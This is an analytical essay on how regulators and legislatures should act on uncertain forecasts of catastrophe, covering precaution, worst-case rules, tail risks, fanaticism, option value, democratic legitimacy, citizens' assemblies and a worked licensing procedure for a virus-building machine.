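The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who "wait for very high strengths of evidence" before accepting that something causes harm. A high standard makes sense in a journal, where a false finding can mislead other researchers for years. A regulator that adopts the same standard treats false positives as much worse than false negatives, perhaps without noticing.

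### How often are early warnings false alarms?

The right standard also depends on how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a danger that wasn't real. They found 88. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, report that only four held up:

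- the 1976 swine flu programme
- a 1977 American decision to put warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener
- American regulators' reluctance to let companies kill germs in food with radiation
- a 1971 American decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned

About a third of the 88 dangers were real, including acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests. For another third, such as cancer from mobile phones, the evidence was not yet conclusive. Most of the rest were alarms that never led to regulation, or cases where critics had considered only one of several dangers.

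Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is "misplaced". Their review shows that critics of regulation often use poor examples, but it doesn't show that false alarms are rare, because four in 88 is a share of the complaints they found, not of all precautionary rules. Most of the cases came from just four sources, so the review probably misses rules that no prominent critic complained about.

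Their definition of a false positive is also strict, requiring at least "high confidence" that the activity had not posed the suspected risk. Scientists seldom reach that level of confidence. The international agency that classifies causes of cancer, for example, had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. Some of the undecided cases may therefore be false alarms that nobody can yet identify. The definition also excludes rules that cost billions to address a real but trivial danger. It excludes the scare over the MMR vaccine too, because governments kept recommending the vaccine even as some British parents stopped using it.

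### Can precaution forbid everything?

Strong versions of the precautionary principle require regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to cause significant harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls these versions "literally paralyzing". He argues that because regulation can also cause harm, they forbid inaction, strict regulation and everything in between.

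Hansen and Tickner illustrate the difficulty with nitrites, which producers add to bacon and ham partly to prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites can react in the body to form carcinogens. A strong precautionary principle would have forbidden officials both to allow nitrites, because of the cancer risk, and to ban them, because of the botulism risk. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after a monitoring programme began, almost no bacon contained detectable amounts of the carcinogens.

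The philosopher Daniel Steel's version of the principle could lead officials to a solution like this one. Its two requirements, which Steel groups together as *proportionality*, are consistency and efficiency. *Consistency* means officials cannot choose a precaution that the same principle would rule out. If a plausible risk of fatal illness is enough to justify action against nitrites, it is also enough to reject a ban that would bring back botulism. *Efficiency* means they should choose the least costly remaining precaution. This answers Sunstein's objection as long as some option passes the consistency test. When none does, officials have to raise the standard of evidence or the severity of harm that justifies action until one passes, and Steel's requirements don't fully determine which to raise.

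In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson proved that several precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with widely accepted principles of rational choice. One of these is that a small enough increase in the risk of disaster can be worth accepting for an ordinary benefit. For example, a family that always chose the option least likely to kill them would never drive to the beach. A version that allows such trades avoids the conflict but is much closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

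### Planning for the worst case

Under the *maximin* rule, a person picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule requires no probabilities, which makes it attractive when they can't be estimated reliably. But it can lead to absurd choices. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that anyone who took it seriously could never cross a street, because they might be hit by a car.

Maximin isn't reliably cautious. A regulator that followed it would reject the $2 billion rule if the rule only made the disaster less likely, because the worst case would still be a $1 trillion loss, plus the cost of the rule. But if the rule cut the loss by a fifth, the regulator would adopt it at any cost below $200 billion, however unlikely the disaster was.

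The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only in special circumstances. He took three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept.

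Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic. Mirror bacteria fit these conditions well. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of disaster, scientists can pursue most of the medical benefits without making a whole organism, and the worst case is dreadful. A technology that millions of people use every day would probably fail the second condition, because its users care a great deal about what they would lose without it.

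Sunstein proposes a less drastic rule for catastrophes. Regulators would calculate the average loss, including very unlikely disasters, and then add a margin of safety, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the average loss it covers. He also suggests that a disaster that kills a thousand times as many people may be more than a thousand times as bad, because the survivors lose the institutions they depend on. If a regulator doubled the weight of catastrophic losses for these reasons, the probability needed to justify the $2 billion rule would fall from 1% to 0.5%. To justify the rule at the forecaster's 0.2%, the regulator would have to multiply those losses by five, and the theory sets no upper limit on the margin.

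*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes. People may be unable to give sharp probabilities, or they may reasonably care more about worse outcomes even when they can. For the second reason, a committee could still want a safety margin after forecasters had agreed on an exact probability.

Perhaps no single rule is right for every danger. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than any one formula. That seems plausible, but officials who can choose a different rule for each case can also choose the one that gives the answer they want. They would be more believable if they named the rule before they saw the estimates.

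### The dismal theorem

All the calculations so far assume that the average loss is a definite number. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that for some catastrophes it may not be. His argument, which he called the "dismal theorem", runs roughly as follows:

1. People have to estimate how widely outcomes can vary, and they have only limited data.
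2. Once they allow for errors in that estimate, extreme outcomes become more likely than a bell curve would suggest. The distribution has a *fat tail*, which means that probabilities fall slowly as disasters get worse.
3. As people become poorer, each remaining dollar matters more to them. In Weitzman's model, its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
4. That value rises faster than the probabilities fall, so adding ever worse disasters to the calculation keeps raising the average value of a dollar saved for the future. The total is infinite, and more data won't make it finite, because any limited amount of data leaves the tail fat.

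An infinite answer would mean that society should give up almost everything to reduce the danger. Weitzman did not recommend this. He made the answer finite by assuming a limit to how much society values its own survival, and then showed how much depends on that limit. In one example, well-being is 1,001 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a share of today's level, and extinction counts as zero. Well-being today is therefore 1,000. A 0.5% chance of extinction lowers the average to 995. People who could remove that chance by consuming less would break even when:

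1,001 − 1/*c* = 995

This gives *c* = 1/6, so they would sacrifice up to 83% of their consumption. Replacing 1,001 with 101, which roughly matches the value people put on their own lives, lowers this to 33%. With 11, it is about 5%. Nobody knows how to measure the right figure for a whole civilisation.

William Nordhaus, an economist who built some of the best-known climate models, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, simplified it to a comparison between two powers of consumption, *c*. Near zero, the probability density of consumption is proportional to *c*^*k*, and the value of another dollar is proportional to 1/*c*^*α*, where *α* measures aversion to risk. The average value of another dollar is finite if *k* + 1 is greater than *α*, so a fat tail alone is not enough to make it infinite.

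Nordhaus then looked at economic collapses in 188 countries since 1950, along with other data, and estimated values of *k* between about 2.3 and 4.5. Weitzman had used an *α* of 2, so these values would make the average finite. Nordhaus also objected to Weitzman's temperatures. Weitzman had used 22 studies to suggest a 5% chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C, partly by averaging each study's extreme estimates. Combining independent studies should narrow the range, so this averaging exaggerates the danger. Nordhaus also took ice-core records as evidence that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the world by more than about 12°C.

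Nordhaus showed that the infinite expected loss in Weitzman's theorem comes from its assumptions, as Weitzman had largely accepted. Nordhaus's data on economic collapses are less convincing, because the theorem is about kinds of disaster that have never happened, which the data can't include. His most useful point for a regulator is that the theorem leaves out the effects of policy. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, their severity is no reason to prefer one rule to another.

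Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about what to do. Weitzman wanted people to decide case by case whether the theorem matters, and he listed pandemics and "runaway computer systems" among the other dangers it might cover. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, the published version of his reply, Nordhaus (2011) found no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis.

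### Should regulators ignore tiny probabilities?

Nordhaus also imagined an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should pay even if the chance of a collision is far below one in a trillion. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*, the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough gain or loss can outweigh anything.

*Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Nick Bostrom developed in 2009, shows why fanaticism is troubling. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to repay you. You don't believe him, but however small a chance you give his story, he can promise a reward large enough to make paying look worthwhile. A regulator could face a similar problem. Suppose someone claims that a chemical has a one in a trillion chance of ending humanity, and counts 10 quadrillion people who might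 otherwise live in the future. The expected toll is then 10,000 lives, so the chemical would take priority over a product that is certain to kill 2,000 people.

A decision rule that treats very small probabilities as zero needs an arbitrary cutoff and can miss small risks that add up. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested a cutoff of one in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying in the next 24 hours and doesn't worry about it. If each of 100,000 factories has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster this year, a regulator that applied Buffon's cutoff to each factory separately would ignore them all, although the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10%.

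Probability cutoffs can also be much too high. Quiggin (2018) notes in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that the IPCC calls any event with a probability below 5% "extremely unlikely". That would include most of the events people insure against, such as a car crash or an early death in any given year.

Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022 through a series of trades. Most people would give up a certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a 99% chance of saving a million, and would probably then accept a slightly lower chance of saving a billion. Enough of these trades lead to the fanatical conclusion that a minuscule chance of saving an astronomical number of people is better than a certainty of saving 1,000. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements must end in something better.

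Regulators don't have to solve this puzzle, because they can screen forecasts by their evidence before multiplying probability by harm. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree that it applies only to realistic possibilities. Courts similarly refuse to accept conjecture. This screening excludes the mugger's claim, which has no evidence behind it. The committee's forecast differs, since its probability of 0.2% a year is 20 times Buffon's cutoff.

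### Plans that work in many futures

*Robust decision-making*, which researchers at RAND developed, lets analysts compare plans without choosing a single probability. They use a computer to test several plans against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find the conditions under which each plan fails, and look for one that does tolerably well in most futures.

Here is a very small version. The full rule costs $2 billion a year and removes 20% of the risk of a $1 trillion loss, while a limited rule costs $300 million and removes 8%. The first three columns of figures give the average yearly gain or loss in billions of dollars. *Regret* is how much worse a plan does than the best plan for the same probability.

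| Plan | If the risk is 0.01% | If it is 1% | If it is 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Limited rule | −0.3 | +0.5 | +3.7 | 4.3 |
| Full rule | −2.0 | 0 | +8.0 | 2.0 |

A regulator that wanted to minimize its largest possible regret would choose the full rule. The table also shows that the limited rule beats doing nothing whenever the yearly risk is above about 0.4%, so the experts need to discuss whether the risk is above that level. They may be able to agree on that even if they can't agree on a figure.

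The method still depends on judgments about probability, because the analysts have to decide which futures to include. If they had stopped at 1.5% instead of 5%, the limited rule would have had the smallest regret. Someone who wanted a strict rule could get one by adding an alarming future to the list, so the analysts should have to defend the range they chose.

Planners can also leave part of the decision until later. London's flood-defence plan, *Thames Estuary 2100*, sets out different sequences of defences for different amounts of sea-level rise. Officials track sea level and other indicators to see when they need to start the next step, so they don't have to agree today on how high the water will be in 2100.

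### When is it worth waiting?

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own, usually called *option value*, when people expect to learn more. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the yearly risk is 5% and a 90% chance that it is 0.01%. The average is about 0.5%, so the $2 billion rule would prevent only about $1 billion in harm a year, less than it costs. But if a year of laboratory tests would show which figure is right, the regulator can wait and adopt the rule only if the risk is 5%. Waiting then gives a 10% chance of a net gain of $8 billion a year, an average of $800 million for each year after the tests.

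Irreversibility can change the answer. Suppose the rule will work only if it takes effect before the product is in millions of homes. A regulator that waits for the tests loses the $800 million a year. It would do better to adopt the rule now, even though the rule fails the simple threshold test, and repeal it if the tests are reassuring. On average, it would lose about $1 billion in the first year and gain $800 million each year after that, so it would be ahead by the third year.

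This depends on the regulator being able to repeal the rule. If the rule closes factories that nobody will rebuild, acting is irreversible too. Weitzman saw both problems in climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, but money spent on clean energy that proves unnecessary can't be recovered either. Warming is slow enough to let people learn and change course, but the climate responds so slowly that they may learn too late.

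Waiting also has no value unless somebody is learning something. Another year without a catastrophe would hardly help a regulator tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. A regulator that postpones a rule should therefore be able to say which test it is waiting for and roughly when the results will arrive.

### Do people already hurt have a stronger claim?

Every method that relies on averages adds together harms to different people, and some philosophers think this can wrong the people who are worst off. T. M. Scanlon imagined a man trapped in a television station under equipment that gives him painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon argued that the station should rescue him at once, however large the audience, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

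Scanlon's view favours the parent of the injured child in some disputes. A cost of $2 billion a year is about $6 for each American, and on this view a great many $6 savings can't be added together to outweigh a child's serious injury. The view gives the parent much less advantage over the forecaster, because each person who died in the catastrophe would have a complaint at least as serious as hers.

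The seriousness of their complaints depends on when the regulator assesses them. Beforehand, each American faces about a one in 170,000 chance of dying in the catastrophe over the decade, so each has a small complaint. After the catastrophe, 100,000 people would have lost their lives. Philosophers disagree about which assessment to use. Judging beforehand takes into account that a person might sensibly accept a small risk in return for a benefit, but it can also make a rule look harmless when everyone knows it will kill somebody.

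Philosophers also disagree about whether a known person in danger has a stronger claim to help than a *statistical victim*, someone who will die but whom nobody can yet name. A country will spend millions to rescue a trapped miner after refusing to spend a smaller sum on mine safety. One defence of this choice is that the miner bears the whole risk alone, while better safety equipment would slightly reduce a small risk for thousands of workers. Critics reply that the next miner to die will be just as real, and that more miners will die if a country always puts rescue ahead of prevention.

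The parent's child is not in the miner's position, however, because a new rule could protect only other children, and nobody can name them yet. Her family may have a strong claim to medical care, compensation and an honest account of what went wrong, and a forecast of some other disaster is no reason to refuse it. But when the committee compares two rules, it is comparing two groups of statistical victims.

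## What makes acting on a forecast legitimate to the people it binds?

Even if the committee believes the forecaster and the forecaster is right, a manufacturer that the new rule puts out of business can still object that nobody gave forecasters the right to close it down. The philosopher David Estlund has argued that being correct about what people should do doesn't give experts authority over them. For example, a doctor who knows what a patient should eat has no right to force the patient to eat it.

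A decision is *legitimate* if the people who made it had the right to make it for everyone it binds, whether or not it was correct. The swine flu programme of 1976 had a good claim to legitimacy because the president proposed it and an elected Congress funded it, although the pandemic never came. If the CDC had ordered the injections without asking either of them, it would have lacked the authority to do so, even if a pandemic had come that autumn.

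### Where the right to decide might come from

The most familiar account is that a rule binds people because someone they elected made it or gave an agency the power to make it. The US Supreme Court has favoured a narrow version, in which agencies get their legitimacy from the president, "on whom all the people vote". Feinstein and Walters, in *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, report that eight of the nine current justices have written or joined opinions along these lines. On this account, a forecast has no authority of its own, however good it is. People who are not yet born have no vote, so legislators will protect them only if today's voters want them to. But a legislature can decide in advance which kinds of forecast justify which actions, and an agency that later acts on such a forecast is carrying out the elected legislature's decision.

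Another account makes legitimacy depend on reasons. John Rawls held that the basic terms on which a state uses its power should be ones that all citizens could reasonably accept, and the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw has argued that agencies earn much of their legitimacy by explaining their decisions. A forecaster who cites only a good record does not meet this standard. Giving reasons suits distant harms better than voting does, because an official can cite harm to someone born in 2090, who cannot vote today. But some reasons are dangerous to publish, such as a detailed account of how someone might start an epidemic.

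People who stress inclusion say that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made, so a consistent version of this principle has to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. For a rule meant to prevent a pandemic, that means nearly everyone alive and many people not yet born. Since they can't all take part, others would have to represent them.

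Finally, an authority may be legitimate because it gets good results. Joseph Raz argued that people should normally obey an authority if they would do better by following it than by relying on their own judgment, as most passengers do when a pilot tells them to sit down. This account helps forecasters most, but it can easily become circular. Nobody can observe a catastrophe that a rule prevented, so the evidence that the rule worked is largely the forecast that people were disputing.

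The committee's own forecast is an easier case than it may seem, because almost everyone who would die within ten years is alive today, and most of them can vote. They don't know which of them would die, but they can understand that each faces a small risk, and they can elect people who promise to accept or reduce it. The people with no voice at all are today's children and those whom a slower or permanent catastrophe would harm.

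### The case against rule by forecasters

Forecasts give power to the people who produce them. Few people can estimate the chance that an AI model will help someone build a weapon, and many of them work for the companies that make the models or for organisations that raise money by warning about them. They choose which dangers to estimate and what counts as a catastrophe. A legislator without their training has to accept their estimate or find another expert to dispute it. Voters can't remove forecasters, and a false alarm usually harms people other than the forecasters who raised it. In 1976, a false alarm about swine flu led to a vaccination campaign, and some of the people vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome.

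In a 2003 essay, Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the use of science in government, argued more broadly that predictive methods such as risk assessment draw attention to what experts can calculate and away from what they can't. She also argued that these methods tend to settle political questions prematurely, because the choice of what to model is made before the debate. People who reject that choice then find it hard to object, since officials ask them for a better model. Jasanoff wanted officials to also ask who would get hurt, who would benefit and how anyone could know.

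Brian Wynne reached a similar conclusion from his interviews with the Cumbrian sheep farmers. In his view, people who distrust official science often understand it well enough, but are judging an institution that has been wrong before and was slow to admit it.

Testimony is one of the few political resources that ordinary people have. LeeAnne Walters needed no degree to tell officials in Flint that her water was brown, and no model could have proved her wrong. If an official can answer such testimony with a forecast of a harm a thousand times larger, no existing injury will ever take priority, because there is no limit to the size of the harm someone can predict. The people who lose most are those whom governments already tend to disbelieve.

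This objection is strong, but a hearing that admits only people who have already been harmed also excludes people. A worker who will fall ill next year has as much at stake as one who fell ill last year, and she stays away only because nobody yet knows she will fall ill. People who have been harmed don't have an equal chance of being heard either, because committees choose their witnesses and a few large organisations recruit most commenters. Ignoring forecasts also doesn't take power away from the people who make them. Exxon's scientists predicted global warming quite accurately, and a government that refused to consider predictions would have left that knowledge with the company.

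The reply shows that absent people's interests count, but not that forecasters may speak for them. A forecaster can estimate how many people a technology might kill in 2080, but has no special knowledge of whether people in 2080 would rather live with the risk or without the technology. Jasanoff's and Wynne's criticisms therefore apply most strongly when the same small group estimates a danger, decides how much of it is acceptable and writes the rule. They apply much less to a group whose estimate anyone can challenge and whose policy preference counts no more than anyone else's.

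### Appointed advocates

An agency could appoint someone to speak for absent people. Rossi and Stack propose that American agencies begin each rulemaking by naming the groups they need to hear from, and end it by reporting whether they did. If a group is regularly missing, the agency would hold a contest to choose an organisation to represent it for perhaps three to five years. The winner would have to comment on every relevant rule or lose the position. Rossi and Stack include children and future generations among the groups that could be represented this way.

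The need is real, since close to a third of the rules agencies proposed in 2018 received no comments. But the scheme is still a proposal, and it has obvious weaknesses. The agency would choose its own critic, and an organisation that uses the title to raise money might be reluctant to annoy the agency. Rossi and Stack count it as an advantage that the scheme needs no public funds, but this also favours organisations that are already rich. The hardest problem is that future people can't sack a bad representative. One group might claim that future people would want a technology banned, and another that they would be poorer and sicker without it. Rossi and Stack would let an agency appoint both groups for complex issues.

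Wales has more experience than most countries with an official advocate for people not yet born. A 2015 law requires its public bodies to meet present needs without compromising those of future generations, and created a Future Generations Commissioner to advise and review them. Ten years later, the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, examined the results. Its report, *Fit for the Future?* (2026), found pockets of good practice but little change across the system. The current commissioner, Derek Walker, told the committee that Wales was not on track to meet the law's seven goals, which range from health to the Welsh language. According to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), public bodies still fail to put long-term thinking ahead of short-term budget pressures.

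The commissioner's powers help explain this. The strongest is a formal review, in which a public body must cooperate and respond to recommendations but need not follow them. Sophie Howe, who carried out the only two reviews so far, said the threat of one had sometimes been enough to get action. The office has about £1.6 million a year to influence a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. Ministers control the office's budget, and a change in accounting rules has stopped the office from saving up for reviews.

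Giving an advocate more power can put the post at risk. Two academics told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that Israel's commissioner for future generations could delay legislation, and that the post lasted only one term. Two cases can't establish a rule, but legislators would understandably be more willing to keep a commissioner who only advises them than one who rivals their power. As a middle course, the committee recommended that the next Welsh government consider letting the Welsh commissioner take public bodies to court, and moving the office's appointment and funding from ministers to the Senedd.

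The Welsh law is weaker evidence about catastrophes than about long-term planning in general, because it deals with gradual problems, such as poor health and river pollution, which already have many victims who can testify.

### Pretending to live in 2060

Researchers in Japan have asked ordinary people to play the part of future people. *Future Design* (Saijo, 2020) reviews experiments from a movement that Saijo helped to found. In the basic game, groups of three represent successive generations and choose in turn. The first group can take 36 units of money or settle for 27. If it takes 36, every later group has nine fewer to choose from. Of 25 groups that played normally, seven (28%) took the smaller sum. In 35 other groups, one member had to speak for the generations to come, and 21 of these groups (60%) took the smaller sum.

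The results were different in Bangladesh. In the rural district of Bogra, adding an imaginary future person raised the share of groups that chose the smaller sum from 74% to 86%. In Dhaka, the capital, it made no difference: 31% chose the smaller sum without the future person and 29% with one. The researchers then had all three players choose first as members of the next generation and again as themselves, and settle any difference between the two answers by majority vote. With this procedure, 85% of groups chose the smaller sum.

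In one experiment, giving some players a second vote to cast on behalf of future people worked badly. Among the players with only one vote who had previously supported an even split with the future, half switched to the option that favoured themselves. They may have felt that somebody else was now looking after the future, which is a reason for caution about appointed advocates too.

The best-known practical test took place in Yahaba, a small Japanese town. In 2015 and 2016, two teams of residents planned for 2060 from the perspective of the present, while two others imagined they were already living in 2060. The present-day teams asked for improvements such as shorter nursery waiting lists. The imaginary residents of 2060 took on slower, more complicated problems and treated existing arrangements as open to change. After similar workshops on the water system in 2017, residents proposed a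 higher water rate, and the town collected an extra 6% the following year with little opposition. But Yahaba had held ordinary workshops about its water since 2008, and Saijo reports that these had already persuaded people that a reliable supply had to be paid for. Without a comparison town, nobody can tell how much the role-playing added. The method has spread anyway, and the University of Osaka lists projects from Yahaba to Hamburg.

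Players in the laboratory game knew exactly what their choice would cost the next group. A Yahaba resident who imagines living in 2060 knows no more than anyone else about whether a catastrophe will have happened by then. Role-playing can therefore make people care more about a predicted harm, but it doesn't help them judge whether the prediction is right.

### Citizens' assemblies

A *citizens' assembly* is a group of people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Ireland's considered climate change in 2017. Its 99 members made 13 recommendations, each backed by at least 80% of the vote. One was to raise taxes on activities that produce a lot of carbon. The government later committed to raising the carbon tax every year until 2030, though it was also under pressure from European targets.

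France held a larger assembly in 2019 and 2020. It asked 150 people how to cut greenhouse gas emissions in a socially just way by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. They made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass these on "without filter", but he rejected three of them and his government weakened others. At their last meeting, members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

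Members of both assemblies relied on scientists' forecasts of how fast the planet would warm, and argued about who should pay to slow the warming. This is a sensible division of labour, but the government chose the question and organisers chose many of the speakers, the kind of influence that worries Jasanoff.

AI assemblies have been smaller. In 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, with 36 members in all, discussed whether an AI system's accuracy matters more than its ability to explain its decisions. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For hiring and criminal justice, they thought explanations mattered at least as much. In 2024, Belgium brought together 60 people over three weekends to discuss AI policy for the European Union and give non-binding advice.

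An assembly could help with a forecast of catastrophe by deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting. Suppose its members would accept 19 unnecessary bans to prevent one deadly outbreak. If the ban would reliably work, officials should impose it once the chance of an outbreak is above 1 in 20. Experts would still have to estimate that chance, but they would no longer decide how high it must be to justify a ban.

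Most people will never sit in an assembly, so its legitimacy also depends on how outsiders see it. Feinstein and Walters cite an experiment in which Irish people judged a hypothetical decision on a basic income fairer and more acceptable if a panel of citizens had taken part. They also cite research showing that approval falls when a government ignores a panel's advice, though explaining why can restore some of it. A study in three American states found that voters largely distrusted such panels.

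### Which procedures do people approve of?

Feinstein and Walters ran two experiments with 5,805 Americans. Participants read that the Federal Aviation Administration was considering raising the retirement age for airline pilots from 65 to 75. In the first experiment, each person read about one randomly chosen procedure and rated the agency on eight qualities, including fairness, legitimacy and accountability. In the second, people chose between pairs of procedures that also differed in how long they would take.

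| Procedure | Average rating (1 to 7) | Delay at which people stop preferring it to a quick decision without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency decides alone | 4.42 | |
| Notice and comment | 4.57 | After about 4 years |
| An agency official comments for the public | 4.75 | About 2 years |
| A panel of ordinary people | 4.76 | About 2 years |
| Notice and comment, with outreach to groups that might not respond | 4.88 | Not even at 8½ years |
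| Talks among airlines, unions, safety groups and passengers | 4.88 | Between 4 and 8½ years |
| The same talks, then notice and comment | 5.05 | |

Trump and Harris voters gave similar answers. Ordinary notice and comment did only slightly better than no participation, and chance could explain the difference. The panel of ordinary people raised the overall rating, but its advantage on the legitimacy question was also small enough to be due to chance.

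The experiments are good evidence that Americans like agencies to seek out a range of views and will wait for them to do so. They are weaker evidence about catastrophes, because nobody in the talks represented future people and nobody told participants that a delay could lead to deaths. If the forecaster is right that the yearly risk is 0.2%, waiting four years for a rule that would remove it means accepting a 0.8% chance of 100,000 deaths.

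Perceived legitimacy also differs from legitimacy itself. An agency could hold a moving public meeting, ignore everything it heard and still get a high rating from people who had only read about the meeting. Feinstein and Walters's participants were rating a description, and the two present their findings as evidence about what people believe, which they distinguish from moral legitimacy. In an earlier experiment by Feinstein, telling people that an agency had relied on experts raised its perceived legitimacy more than telling them it had used notice and comment. The public may therefore accept a rule based on a forecast simply because experts made the forecast, which is what critics of technocracy fear.

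### A worked procedure

The case of the desktop machine that builds viruses from digital instructions shows how a government might meet these objections. Officials want to restrict its sale to licensed laboratories, but the 30 experts' estimates of the chance of a deadly outbreak range from 0.01% to 30%, with a median of 2%.

The legislature first decides what duties the agency may impose and how strong the evidence must be for each, perhaps after hearing from a citizens' assembly. This keeps the people who estimate the danger from also deciding how much of it everyone else should accept.

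The agency then opens two records. One holds testimony, for instance from a technician whose colleagues share their passwords and a patient who depends on a drug that a small clinic developed with the machine. The other holds forecasts, with the data and methods behind them. Separate records make it harder to use a vivid story as if it were a statistic. The manufacturer can't offer one grateful patient as proof that misuse is rare, and campaigners can't use a family bereaved by ordinary flu to make the 30% estimate seem more credible than the 2% one. If the technician's account changes a forecast, the forecaster has to report the change and its size.

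Next, the agency publishes all 30 estimates with the experts' reasons, employers and financial interests, and gives dissenters space to explain why they disagree. That guards against an official who presents a range as a certainty, as the health secretary did in 1976, and against a company that pays for the estimate it wants. If publishing a reason could help an attacker, an outside reviewer with security clearance reads it instead and reports whether it supports the published figure. Otherwise officials could hide a weak forecast by calling it secret. A fixed deadline also keeps officials from waiting until the trends look good. Welsh ministers, for example, must publish a report on future trends within 12 months of each election, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026).

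Manufacturers' duties increase as the evidence gets stronger. At first, they only have to keep a register of buyers and report near misses. If tests show that untrained people can use the machine, manufacturers must add software that refuses dangerous instructions. The agency restricts sales only if people can get round the software. A large company therefore can't use a weak forecast to get its smaller competitors banned, and no company can use the lack of evidence for a ban as an excuse to do nothing. The register and near-miss reports also provide some of the missing evidence, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

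The agency sets the triggers before anyone knows the results. Suppose 20 volunteers with no laboratory training try to make the machine build a harmless virus, and manufacturers must add the software if three or more succeed. If each volunteer has a 5% chance of success, the test will trigger the duty by mistake about 8% of the time. If each has a 25% chance, it will fail to trigger the duty about 9% of the time. People can argue about those error rates fairly before anyone knows whom the result will help. Without a fixed trigger, a manufacturer could dismiss three successes as a fluke, or a nervous official could treat one as an emergency.

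Near-miss reports guard against concealment. Manufacturers and laboratories must report a stolen machine or a blocked attempt to build a dangerous virus, even if nobody got hurt. People hide mistakes when they expect punishment, so the reports could go to an office separate from the regulator. American pilots have sent such reports to NASA since 1976, and the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly.

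Each duty expires after four years unless the agency renews it with current evidence. This prevents a rule based on a false alarm from becoming permanent because some companies profit from it. Four years without the harm are not enough reason to drop a duty, since a harm with a 2% chance of occurring per decade would be absent from about 99% of four-year periods. Renewal should depend on the tests and the near misses. A decision to do nothing should also expire, or officials could dismiss a forecast permanently by rejecting it once.

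Finally, the agency scores the forecasters, so that those who wrongly raise or dismiss alarms for years lose credibility. One common method, the *Brier score*, squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. After a decade without an outbreak, an expert who said 2% would score 0.0004 and one who said 0.01% would score almost zero, which hardly separates them. The agency should therefore also ask about things it will soon know, such as whether three volunteers will succeed. If they do, an expert who said 70% scores 0.09 and one who said 10% scores 0.81. The score on one question is weak evidence, but scores on 50 would give the next panel some basis for deciding whom to believe.

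Governments already use many of these steps separately, but nobody knows how well they would work together. The agency would still choose which forecasts deserve a record, so people outside it need a right to petition and a deadline for the reply. The procedure also depends on some warning. If the first person to misuse the machine succeeds, the outbreak could begin before any trigger is met. The legislature's only chance to prevent it would then have been when it chose the duties that applied from the first day.
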